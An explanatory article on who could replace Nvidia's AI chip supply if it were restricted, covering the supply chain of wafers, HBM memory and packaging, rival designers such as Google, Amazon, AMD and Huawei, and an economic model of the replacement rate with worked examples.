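# Who would fill the gap if Nvidia's AI chips were restricted: rival designers, Huawei and alternative hardware

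## What can be restricted, and what could take its place

Nvidia is an American company that designs AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI systems. AI companies need these chips in very large numbers, and Nvidia's provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. People who want to slow AI development, globally or in one country, therefore often propose limiting what Nvidia may produce or to whom it may sell. Critics usually reply that other suppliers would replace Nvidia's supply. How much they could replace depends on who else can make such chips, which factories they use, and what the restriction covers.

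### How an AI chip works and who makes it

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that specialises in multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), performing many multiplications at once. AI models consist mostly of such tables. In training, a developer runs data through a model and adjusts its numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both require a lot of computing capacity, or compute. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips for computer graphics.

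AI chip production starts with design, and the largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPU chip, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For AI chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which has about 90% of the world's manufacturing capacity at the most advanced process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors, so a chip of the same size can do more arithmetic. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre-class process and Google's TPU v7 uses a 3-nanometre one. US export rules restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so it relies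 increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's best mass-production process is 7-nanometre-class and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Foundries also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a vertical stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four big American designers spent on components at the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024.

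Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than a circuit board. TSMC fabricates the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them roughly eight weeks before, so a change in one designer's orders takes months to affect the supply of finished chips.

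Server manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell build the finished chips into servers with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and Nvidia often sells through such companies. The servers go into data centres, most of which belong to a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, get almost all of their compute from cloud providers.

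Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Makers of phones, personal computers and networking chips took most of the other wafers, so an AI chip designer that wanted more could outbid a phone maker for them. Extra memory or packaging was much harder to get, because almost all of it already went into AI chips, and a large part of that into Nvidia's.

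### Nvidia's share, and what the share is a share of

Chips differ so much in computing power that the number sold is a poor measure of supply. Supply is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's 2022 chip, which was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips sold. A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

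By that measure, Nvidia had supplied over 66% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, with about half of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit, puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. That gives Nvidia 65.5% of the quarter's total and Google about 22%.

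Both have grown since. Nvidia's compute capacity reached 18.3 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*, which takes the figure from Epoch AI via Bloomberg Economics. Google is the rival gaining most visibly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the compute in its TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, while the number of chips rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

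All these numbers are estimates, and those for Nvidia's rivals are less certain because Nvidia discloses a good deal about its sales, while Google and Amazon mostly install their own chips and disclose less. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total compute of Google's TPUs by 36%, and in March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million. We can safely put Nvidia's share at the end of 2025 at roughly two-thirds, but the estimates for other companies are too uncertain to support precise figures.

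H100e also measures only one property of a chip. Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT, both current products, show how much a comparison depends on which property is measured. The specifications below come from Epoch AI, which assumed a price for the Huawei chip because no authoritative one exists. A petaflop per second is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | 950DTs needed to match one B300 |
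|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second | 2 |
| Peak arithmetic speed (4-bit) | 13.5 petaflops per second | 2 petaflops per second | 6.75 |

If Huawei sold three of these chips for every two that Nvidia sold, Huawei would rank first by units, but Nvidia would rank first by revenue, bandwidth and arithmetic. At three to one, Huawei would also lead on revenue and bandwidth, but Nvidia would still have supplied more than twice the arithmetic. Actual volumes are far from either ratio. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Huawei chips of all types against 5.9 million from Nvidia, about a quarter as many. In compute, that is 880,000 H100e against 23 million, or less than 4%. Relative to Nvidia, Huawei therefore looks more than six times as large by unit count as by compute. The H100e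 totals weight operations by the number of bits each one handles, so they should not be added to the 8-bit figures above.

Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth matters more depends on the task. Arithmetic speed matters most in training and when a model reads a long prompt. When a model writes its answer, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits the speed.

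Epoch AI has tried to capture this with an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the chips sold up to mid-2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. Their inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, but their capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone made up about 73% of the agentic capacity but 50% of the peak arithmetic, according to a Russian-language account of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If the index is right, H100e understates what companies that mainly run agents would lose with Nvidia's newest chips. The index is still a rough model, though. In a check with one large language model, Kimi K3, a Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted throughput.

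### Three restrictions and two goals

Proposals to "restrict Nvidia" can mean at least three things.

The first kind of restriction caps one firm's output. Nvidia could order only a limited number of chips, whoever the customer was. TSMC and the memory makers would keep their production lines, so Google, Amazon and AMD, which are short of wafers, packaging and memory, could bid for the capacity that Nvidia gave up.

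Of the three restrictions, only a ban on sales to one country has a long record. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. Such a ban need not reduce the number of chips Nvidia makes. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell to China. Buyers in the barred country then look for domestic chips, smuggled chips, or chips they can rent in foreign data centres.

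The third would cap everything the leading factories make for AI. It would bind Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, since all four depend on TSMC. They could divide the permitted total differently but could not raise it, and any replacement would have to come from outside that supply chain. The effect would depend heavily on which input a government limited. Rationing advanced wafers would also reduce the supply for phones and computers, and AI companies could outbid those industries for what was left. Packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so a limit there would be harder to avoid.

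All three policies affect only new chips. The world had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already in operation, and that stock would go on training and running models under any of these policies. But new chips could soon match it. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 million H100e, and at that pace they would equal all previous sales in a little over a year. They would do so sooner if growth continued, since quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

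Whether a substitute defeats a restriction depends on what the restriction is for. If the aim is to slow AI everywhere, the world's total compute must end up lower than it would otherwise have been. Policymakers who want to slow one rival need only that rival to have less, and may be happy for everyone else to have more. When an American laboratory that cannot get Nvidia chips rents Google's TPUs instead, the worldwide slowdown fails to that extent, but China's position is unchanged. When an Nvidia chip goes to Texas instead of Beijing, China has one chip fewer and the world has as many as before. If Huawei then makes an extra chip because its customers can no longer buy from Nvidia, China recovers part of its loss and the world total rises. A ban on sales to one country can therefore succeed against that country while slightly increasing the world's compute.

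The two goals also differ in scale. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. If China had received none of this compute, and nobody else had received its chips instead, the world would have had about a tenth less new compute. Policies aimed at China can therefore affect China a great deal while barely changing the global total.

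### The possible substitutes

Other suppliers would make good some share of the withheld compute, the replacement rate, and they fall into four groups:

- Other designers who use TSMC, chiefly Google, Amazon and AMD. Google long kept its TPUs mainly for its own data centres and now places them with outside customers, Anthropic above all, as described in Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia’s Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business*.
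- Chinese designers. Huawei is the largest; The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* also names Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon.
- Nvidia chips that reach users in spite of the restriction, through smuggling or through rental from data centres abroad, and older chips that owners keep in service for longer.
- Hardware that computes in a different way from a GPU, such as processors the size of a whole silicon wafer or chips that calculate with light.

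## How to calculate how much of a cut is replaced

Suppose a government makes Nvidia sell slightly fewer chips worldwide. At the old price, buyers now want more compute than suppliers offer, so the price rises until some buyers buy less and some rivals produce more, which together close the gap. The replacement rate is the share of the cut that rivals replace. If Nvidia sells 100 fewer units and rivals sell 30 more than they otherwise would have, the rate is 30%.

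The calculation is standard for limits on oil production. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) use it in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* to work out how much more oil other producers supply when someone closes an oil field, and call the increase market leakage.

### A small cut when rivals depend on their own capacity

The rate depends on three quantities:

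- s is the rivals' share of total supply.
- e_R is the rivals' supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%.
- e_D is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Economists usually write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here.

Call total supply Q and suppose the price rises by x percent. The rivals supply s·Q, so they add x% of s·Q·e_R. Buyers take Q in total, so they give up x% of Q·e_D. These two amounts must add up to what Nvidia withheld, and dividing the rivals' amount by the sum gives the replacement rate:

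L0 = s·e_R / (s·e_R + e_D)

Both x and Q cancel, so the calculation doesn't require the size of the market or of the price rise. Prest and colleagues write the same result as η / (η − ε), where ε is the (negative) demand elasticity and η is the average supply elasticity of all producers, weighted by how much each supplies. A producer that cannot respond to the price adds zero to that average. Nvidia cannot respond when held at its limit, so η falls to s·e_R.

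Suppose Nvidia supplies 65 of 100 units of compute, so s = 0.35, which is close to the rivals' real share at the end of 2025. If e_R = 0.2 and e_D = 1, then L0 = 0.07 / 1.07, or about 6.5%. If Nvidia withholds one unit, the price rises by about 0.93%, rivals add 0.065 units, and buyers go without the other 0.935.

Rivals replace more of the cut when AI companies are less willing to go without compute, because the price rises further before buyers give up. With e_D at 0.2 instead of 1, L0 rises to 26%.

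In Prest and colleagues' central estimates, closing a source of oil lowers emissions by 40–50% of what the withheld oil would have caused over its life cycle, so replacement oil cancels roughly half of the benefit. Some opponents of limits on oil production claim that other producers replace every barrel. That would happen only if buyers ignored the price altogether or rivals could supply any amount without a price rise, and Prest and colleagues consider both implausible.

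### When rivals can take over Nvidia's factory capacity

A chip designer can often use the factory capacity that a competitor gives up, as Google, Amazon and AMD could with Nvidia's. The formula for oil leaves this out because an oil producer cannot pump from a competitor's closed well. Applying the formula to chips therefore requires two more quantities. Let f be the fraction of the released capacity that rivals take over, and let g be the compute they get from each unit of that capacity relative to what Nvidia got.

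Of every unit of compute that Nvidia withholds, rivals then restore f·g directly, with no rise in the price of chips. What is still missing, 1 − f·g, works on the market like an ordinary cut, and rivals replace a share L0 of it by other means. The total is:

L = f·g + (1 − f·g)·L0

Suppose, again only for illustration, that rivals take 90% of the released capacity (f = 0.9) and get 80% as much compute from it (g = 0.8). The direct part is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28, multiplied by an L0 of 6.5%, adds about 0.02, so L is about 74%. That is more than eleven times L0, with the same rivals and the same response to price. If phone makers took half of the released capacity, f would fall to 0.5 and L to about 44%.

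To avoid counting the same chips twice, e_R must cover only what rivals can add without Nvidia's old capacity, for instance by outbidding phone makers for wafers or ordering from another foundry. g depends on which input is scarce. If memory is the bottleneck, a rival chip that needs a lot of memory for its speed will have a low g, even if it uses wafers efficiently.

The estimate also depends on how TSMC sets its prices. Its chief executive has told shareholders that demand for AI chips will exceed the company's capacity for years and that he will keep prices stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time…’*. If TSMC allocates scarce capacity without raising its price, a rival cannot get much more by offering to pay more, which keeps e_R low. But customers are then already waiting for any capacity Nvidia gives up, which suggests that f is high. In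 that case, the price mechanism behind L0 describes the market poorly, but the direct term f·g still applies.

The direct term is zero if the government caps the factories' total AI output, because Nvidia's capacity is then not available to anyone else. It is also zero under a ban on sales to one country, because Nvidia keeps its capacity and sells elsewhere. Calculating the replacement rate inside that country requires the country's own figures for s, e_R and e_D, with smuggled and rented chips counted as rival supply.

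### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to have estimated the supply or demand elasticity of AI chips in a form that fits these formulas. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), Hull and Sattath needed a demand elasticity for matrix multiplication to predict the electricity use of a new kind of cryptocurrency mining. They knew of no estimates and listed studies of cloud computing as the nearest substitutes. One estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early public cloud in 2013. A more recent one found averages between 0.629 and 0.942 for different groups of rented virtual machines, and another found about 0.5.

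*Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, is the source of the 2013 figure and also covers physical servers. It found that demand was extremely inelastic for both server sales and server rental, and only modestly elastic for the public cloud. Servers are the closest of these goods to AI chips, so this is some reason to set e_D well below 1, although the market it studied predates the AI boom.

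Other evidence concerns what AI companies sell, which they price by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many AI models. Several providers there offer the same open-source model at different prices, so daily prices and usage can be compared without differences between models affecting the result. A provider whose price was 1% higher had 1.11% less usage.

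That number is too high for e_D, because a customer who leaves one provider can get the same model from another, which leaves total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, so part of the measured response is not the customers' choice. However, firms need time to decide how much to use AI, and a study of daily price changes misses that slower response, which pushes the estimate down.

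The elasticity is lower still for chips than for tokens, because chips are only part of the cost of producing a token. If chips made up half the price of a token, a 10% rise in chip prices would raise token prices by 5%, so an elasticity of 1 for tokens would become roughly 0.5 for chips. None of these studies measures how spending on training responds to price.

*Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses newer data. It reports that token prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August 2026. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49% among the 1% of firms that spend most, and 9% at the median firm. When spending rises as prices fall, buyers have increased their purchases by more than enough to offset the lower price, as they would if demand were elastic. But demand was growing anyway as models improved, and two months of data cannot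 separate that growth from the effect of price. Flight calls the evidence tentative and complains that there is little good data.

Modellers have had to assume a price elasticity for AI computing. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses values between −0.2 and −0.7, on the grounds that electricity and compute make up a small share of the value of AI services.

Supply elasticity is even less well measured. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. So owners had little spare capacity to offer when prices rose. But elasticity can't be calculated from these figures, because chips ordered long before kept arriving throughout those months, regardless of the rental price.

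*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the cost of adding compute in a given period rises with the pace of expansion raised to a power greater than 2. With a power of 3, the cost of the last unit would rise roughly with the square of the pace once expansion was fast, and supply elasticity would approach 0.5. This elasticity is for the whole industry, and the assumption behind it is based on the long lead times of chip factories, not on a measured response to price.

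e_D could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2. With s and e_R as in the first example, L0 falls from 26% to 5.5% as e_D rises across that range. When rivals can take over Nvidia's capacity, as in the second example, L falls only from 79% to 74%. For a worldwide cap on Nvidia alone, finding out f and g is thus much more useful than improving the estimates of demand.

### One quarter, two years and ten years

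Chips take months to make, so within one quarter of a cut rivals can sell little beyond what they had already ordered, and e_R and f are both close to zero. Buyers cannot adjust much either, since they have already planned their models and built their data centres. Prest and colleagues note that elasticities in the oil market are often indistinguishable from zero over a few months or less, and often much larger in the long run.

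The replacement rate can be the same in both cases, because L0 depends on the ratio of the two responses. If e_R and e_D are both a tenth of their values in the first example, L0 is still 6.5%, but the price rises by more than 9% for every 1% of supply that Nvidia withholds, instead of 0.93%.

Over two years, rivals can order more wafers, secure memory and use the manufacturing capacity Nvidia gave up to make new designs. New factories help only at the end of that period, if at all. *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

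Past growth in AI compute may also overstate how much rivals could expand to replace a cut, because one source of that growth may soon run out. Dwarkesh Patel's blog post *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, written under a self-imposed two-hour limit, divides the yearly tripling of AI labs' compute into a factor of 1.4 from better chip technology, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking advanced wafers away from other devices. He expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take. A shortage of extreme ultraviolet machines limits new factories until at least 2030. If he is right, rivals could replace less of a cut in 2028 than of the same cut in 2026.

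In ten years, companies can build factories, memory plants and the machines that go into them, and new designers can enter the market. Buyers also have more options, such as algorithms that need less compute. The values below are invented to show the pattern, with s at 0.35 and g at 0.8 throughout.

| Time after the cut | e_R | e_D | f | L0 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
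| Two years | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 18% | 64% |
| Ten years | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 41% | 84% |

The relevant row depends on the purpose of the cut. For oil, Prest and colleagues recommend long-run elasticities, partly because oil can be stored for use in later years. Nobody can store computing time, so a chip made in 2036 does not make up for a training run that did not happen in 2027. If the purpose is to delay AI by two years, the relevant figure is how much supply rivals replace in the first two years, even if they eventually replace most of it.

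### Why the formula fails for very large cuts

An elasticity describes how buyers and sellers respond to price changes near the current price. A 1% cut in compute keeps the price in that range, but removing Nvidia, which accounts for about two-thirds of all compute, pushes the price outside it.

Even if elasticities never changed, the formula would be inaccurate for a complete withdrawal. In the first example, it predicts that rivals replace 6.5% of Nvidia's 65 units, or about 4 units. Solving the full equations gives a different result: the price rises to about 2.4 times its previous level, and rivals sell nearly 42 units instead of 35, replacing about 10% of Nvidia's units.

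In reality the elasticities would change too, in both directions. Rivals might run out of memory or packaging, and a higher price would then bring no more chips for a year or two. But a price that more than doubled might attract companies that a 5% rise would not, or persuade governments to pay for factories.

The fraction f is just as unstable. Rivals could probably find customers and finished designs for a little extra capacity. But if Nvidia withdrew completely, with f at 0.9 and g at 0.8, they would have to grow from 35 units to about 82 just by taking over its old capacity. They would need far more networking equipment, engineers and working software, and customers would have to rewrite programs made for Nvidia's chips. For a cut of that size, it is better to count the wafers, packages and memory each supplier could get each year.

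### A rival's share can rise while total compute falls

News reports often measure replacement by market share, which is easy to find and to misread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Nvidia sells 65 units and its rivals sell 35, and that a government then limits Nvidia to 25.

| Situation | Nvidia | Rivals | Total | Rivals' share | Share of the cut replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 65 | 35 | 100 | 35% | – |
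| Rivals add nothing | 25 | 35 | 60 | 58% | 0% |
| Rivals add 10 units | 25 | 45 | 70 | 64% | 25% |
| Rivals add 40 units | 25 | 75 | 100 | 75% | 100% |

The rivals' share rises from 35% to 58% even if they make no extra chips, because the total has shrunk. If they add 10 units, they hold almost two-thirds of the market, but buyers still have 30% less compute. Their share is only 17 percentage points higher with complete replacement than with none. Reports of Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market also don't show how much of a cut has been replaced unless they give China's total supply.

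Sales totals can also mislead, because the AI chip market is growing fast. Suppose rivals' sales would have grown from 35 units to 50 in the year after the cut even without it, and they reach 55. Rivals have sold 20 more units than the year before, but only 5 of those replace Nvidia's. The 50 has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what rivals would have sold without the cut. Prest and colleagues have the same difficulty with oil. Nobody can observe which barrels a producer pumped only because another field closed, so estimates of leakage usually come from models.

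## Rival designers who use the same factories

If a government caps only Nvidia's output, Google, Amazon and AMD can bid for the factory capacity that Nvidia no longer uses. How much of the lost compute they could replace depends on whether their chips can use the wafers, packaging and memory that Nvidia gives up, and whether Nvidia's customers can run their software on those chips.

### Who uses the wafers, packaging and memory

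Nvidia takes more than half of each input to AI chips. In the table, the 2025 shares are Epoch AI's estimates, and the 2026 shares are based on forecasts in *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a Morgan Stanley note to investors.

| Input | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-type packaging, 2025 | 59% | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| CoWoS-type packaging, 2026 | 59% | 18% | 9% | 7% |
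| HBM, 2025 | 69% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| HBM, 2026 | 61% | 22% | 8% | 6% |
| Processor wafers for AI chips, 2026 | 59% | 25% | 3% | 8% |

The two years are only roughly comparable because Epoch AI measures HBM by value, while Chan and colleagues measure it in gigabytes. Also, more than a third of AMD's packaging in 2026 is for ordinary server processors. The last row covers only AI chips. Of all advanced wafers, including those for phones and computers, Nvidia used about 7% in 2025 and the other three designers used less than 3% combined.

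Google's orders reach TSMC through Broadcom and, for one of its newest chips, through the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. The other technology companies' own chips are still a small business. Chan and colleagues expect about 170,000 of Microsoft's Maia chips in 2026, against 4.1 million TPUs and 1.7 million of Amazon's Trainium 3. Meta's MTIA chip will also ship in much lower volumes than the TPU, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). OpenAI is still developing a chip with Broadcom. For the next two years, replacements for Nvidia's chips would therefore have to come mainly from Google, Amazon and AMD.

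The scarcest input keeps changing. In early 2025 it was packaging, when the four big designers used 99% of the world's CoWoS capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and by the end of the year the four designers used 84% of CoWoS but 97% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues judged those wafers to be the scarcest input. They expect that for two years a customer will get more wafers only if another gives some up, because TSMC has no spare cleanroom space for more machines.

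Other TSMC customers are waiting for any capacity that a cap on Nvidia freed up. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that 3-nanometre wafers and packaging were both in short supply, and that Amazon's chip subsidiary had recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity. The chief executives of AMD and Broadcom asked for more capacity in their speeches when TSMC broke ground on a new Arizona factory, according to the Taiwanese news report *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁* (聯合新聞網). Broadcom's Hock Tan recalled that when he asked TSMC's chief executive for more as a friend, he was told that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were good friends too.

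The research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to need 400,000 more CoWoS wafers in 2027 than in 2026, and Broadcom and MediaTek to need 393,000 between them for the whole year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Capping Nvidia at its 2026 level would therefore free enough packaging to double the supply of TPUs.

### From a freed wafer to a finished chip

A chip design is made for a specific manufacturing process. By Chan and colleagues' figures, about three-quarters of the wafers for Nvidia's AI processors in 2026 are 4-nanometre, because Nvidia still sells more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips, their 3-nanometre successors. Google cannot make its 3-nanometre TPU v7 on a Blackwell production line. It could order more of the older v6e, a 5-nanometre-class chip that it was still buying in early 2026, or wait for TSMC to convert the line. On the 3-nanometre process,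 Google already uses more wafers for AI processors than Nvidia does, about 284,000 against 165,000. As Nvidia moves to Rubin in 2027, the wafers it would give up under restrictions will better match what its rivals need.

Packaging has a similar problem. TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the layer that connects the dies. Nvidia mostly uses CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into an organic layer. TPUs mostly use CoWoS-S, which has one large piece of silicon, and Trainium uses CoWoS-R, which has no silicon in the layer. AMD's newest chips use CoWoS-L, so AMD could take over Nvidia's lines with the least adjustment. TSMC can convert lines, and it has done so in the other direction, from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, for Nvidia after AMD and Broadcom gave up capacity because of weak demand, according to a Morgan Stanley note described by Wccftech. Conversion may require new machines,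 though, and suppliers now take up to eight months to deliver chipmaking tools, up from three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Rivals could more easily use the memory that Nvidia would have bought. Nvidia's B300 uses the same 12-layer HBM3e as Trainium 3 and Google's eighth-generation TPUs, and its Rubin chips use the newer HBM4, as does AMD's MI400 series. But memory makers could respond to a cap by making less HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues report that by early 2026 ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more profitable. Rivals would probably have to pay more to keep Nvidia's share of HBM production from being replaced by ordinary memory for servers and phones.

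Contracts add to the delay. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. Unless a government released Nvidia from such commitments or let it resell them, the capacity could stand idle during legal disputes. Rivals also cannot recover what Nvidia has already used. When the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, in April 2025, 600,000 to 700,000 of them were left in stock, and their wafers, packaging and memory were of no use to Google or AMD.

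Even with a finished design and a willing foundry, a new order takes about two quarters. An advanced wafer needs roughly three months in the factory, and Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks between a finished wafer and a shipped chip. So rivals could add very little in the first two quarters after an unexpected cap. In the third and fourth, they could ship more of their existing chips, made from freed 3-nanometre wafers. Converted packaging and wafer lines would probably start adding output in the fourth to sixth quarters. A chip redesigned for a different process would take two years or more. If the government announced the cap six months ahead, rivals could order early and avoid most of the initial two-quarter delay.

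### How the chips compare

The chips differ in how much arithmetic they get from each unit of the scarce inputs. The table uses the makers' own ratings for peak 8-bit arithmetic, in petaflops, and Chan and colleagues' estimates of memory and of the number of chips that fit on a packaging wafer. The last two columns show arithmetic per unit of packaging and per unit of memory, with the B300 set at 1.

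| Chip | Memory (GB) | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | Chips per packaging wafer | Arithmetic per packaging wafer | Arithmetic per GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 4.5 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 17.5 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 | 4.6 | 16 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 144 | 2.5 | 17 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 | 5.0 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 | 20 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

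If rivals took over the factory capacity meant for Nvidia's B300, they would produce almost as much compute with it as Nvidia, and Google would produce somewhat more. Nvidia's Rubin is much harder to match. With the same amount of packaging, Google's TPU v7 provides about half as much compute as Rubin, and Amazon's Trainium 3 provides less than a third. AMD's MI455X provides more compute than Rubin per packaging wafer and about a quarter less per gigabyte of memory, but AMD is only starting to produce it in volume. Google's eighth-generation chips are faster than the v7 and should narrow the gap.

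Comparing the chips by wafer gives a similar result. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if phone companies gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 extra Rubin chips or 1.5 million extra TPU v7s. At the ratings above, the TPUs would provide a little over half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the Rubin chips.

Peak ratings are a poor guide to the performance a customer gets, which also depends on software and the network between chips. A better sign is that leading developers have used these chips for their best models. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains and serves Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. There is less evidence for AMD's chips, and most of it comes from serving models rather than training them. Meta has run its largest Llama 3.1 model on AMD's MI300X, and Microsoft has used the same chip to run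 OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

Nvidia's chips are expensive compared with Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 in Nvidia's usual configuration sells for $38,000 to $49,000, and that the slightly older B200 costs only about $6,400 to produce. Its estimates of TPU shipments and of Google's payments to Broadcom in early 2026 imply that Google paid roughly $12,000 per TPU, averaged over the v6e and the v7. A v7 has about the same peak arithmetic performance as a B300, and Google probably gets it for well under half the price. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, but outside buyers of TPUs pay Google a margin too.

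### Who can buy a TPU

Until recently, Google kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out only some of them, so a cap on Nvidia would have hurt OpenAI or Meta even if Google had doubled its output. In 2026 it began selling TPUs for use in customers' own buildings, although it still keeps most for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Bloomberg Intelligence expects these sales, including related hardware and software, to grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028 (The Straits Times, *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*). The forecast excludes TPUs rented through Google Cloud.

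The buyers of Google's TPUs include several of Nvidia's largest customers. In late October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first big cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that about $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Meta is close to renting about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a company backed by Google's parent and the investment firm Blackstone, but has not signed, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026).

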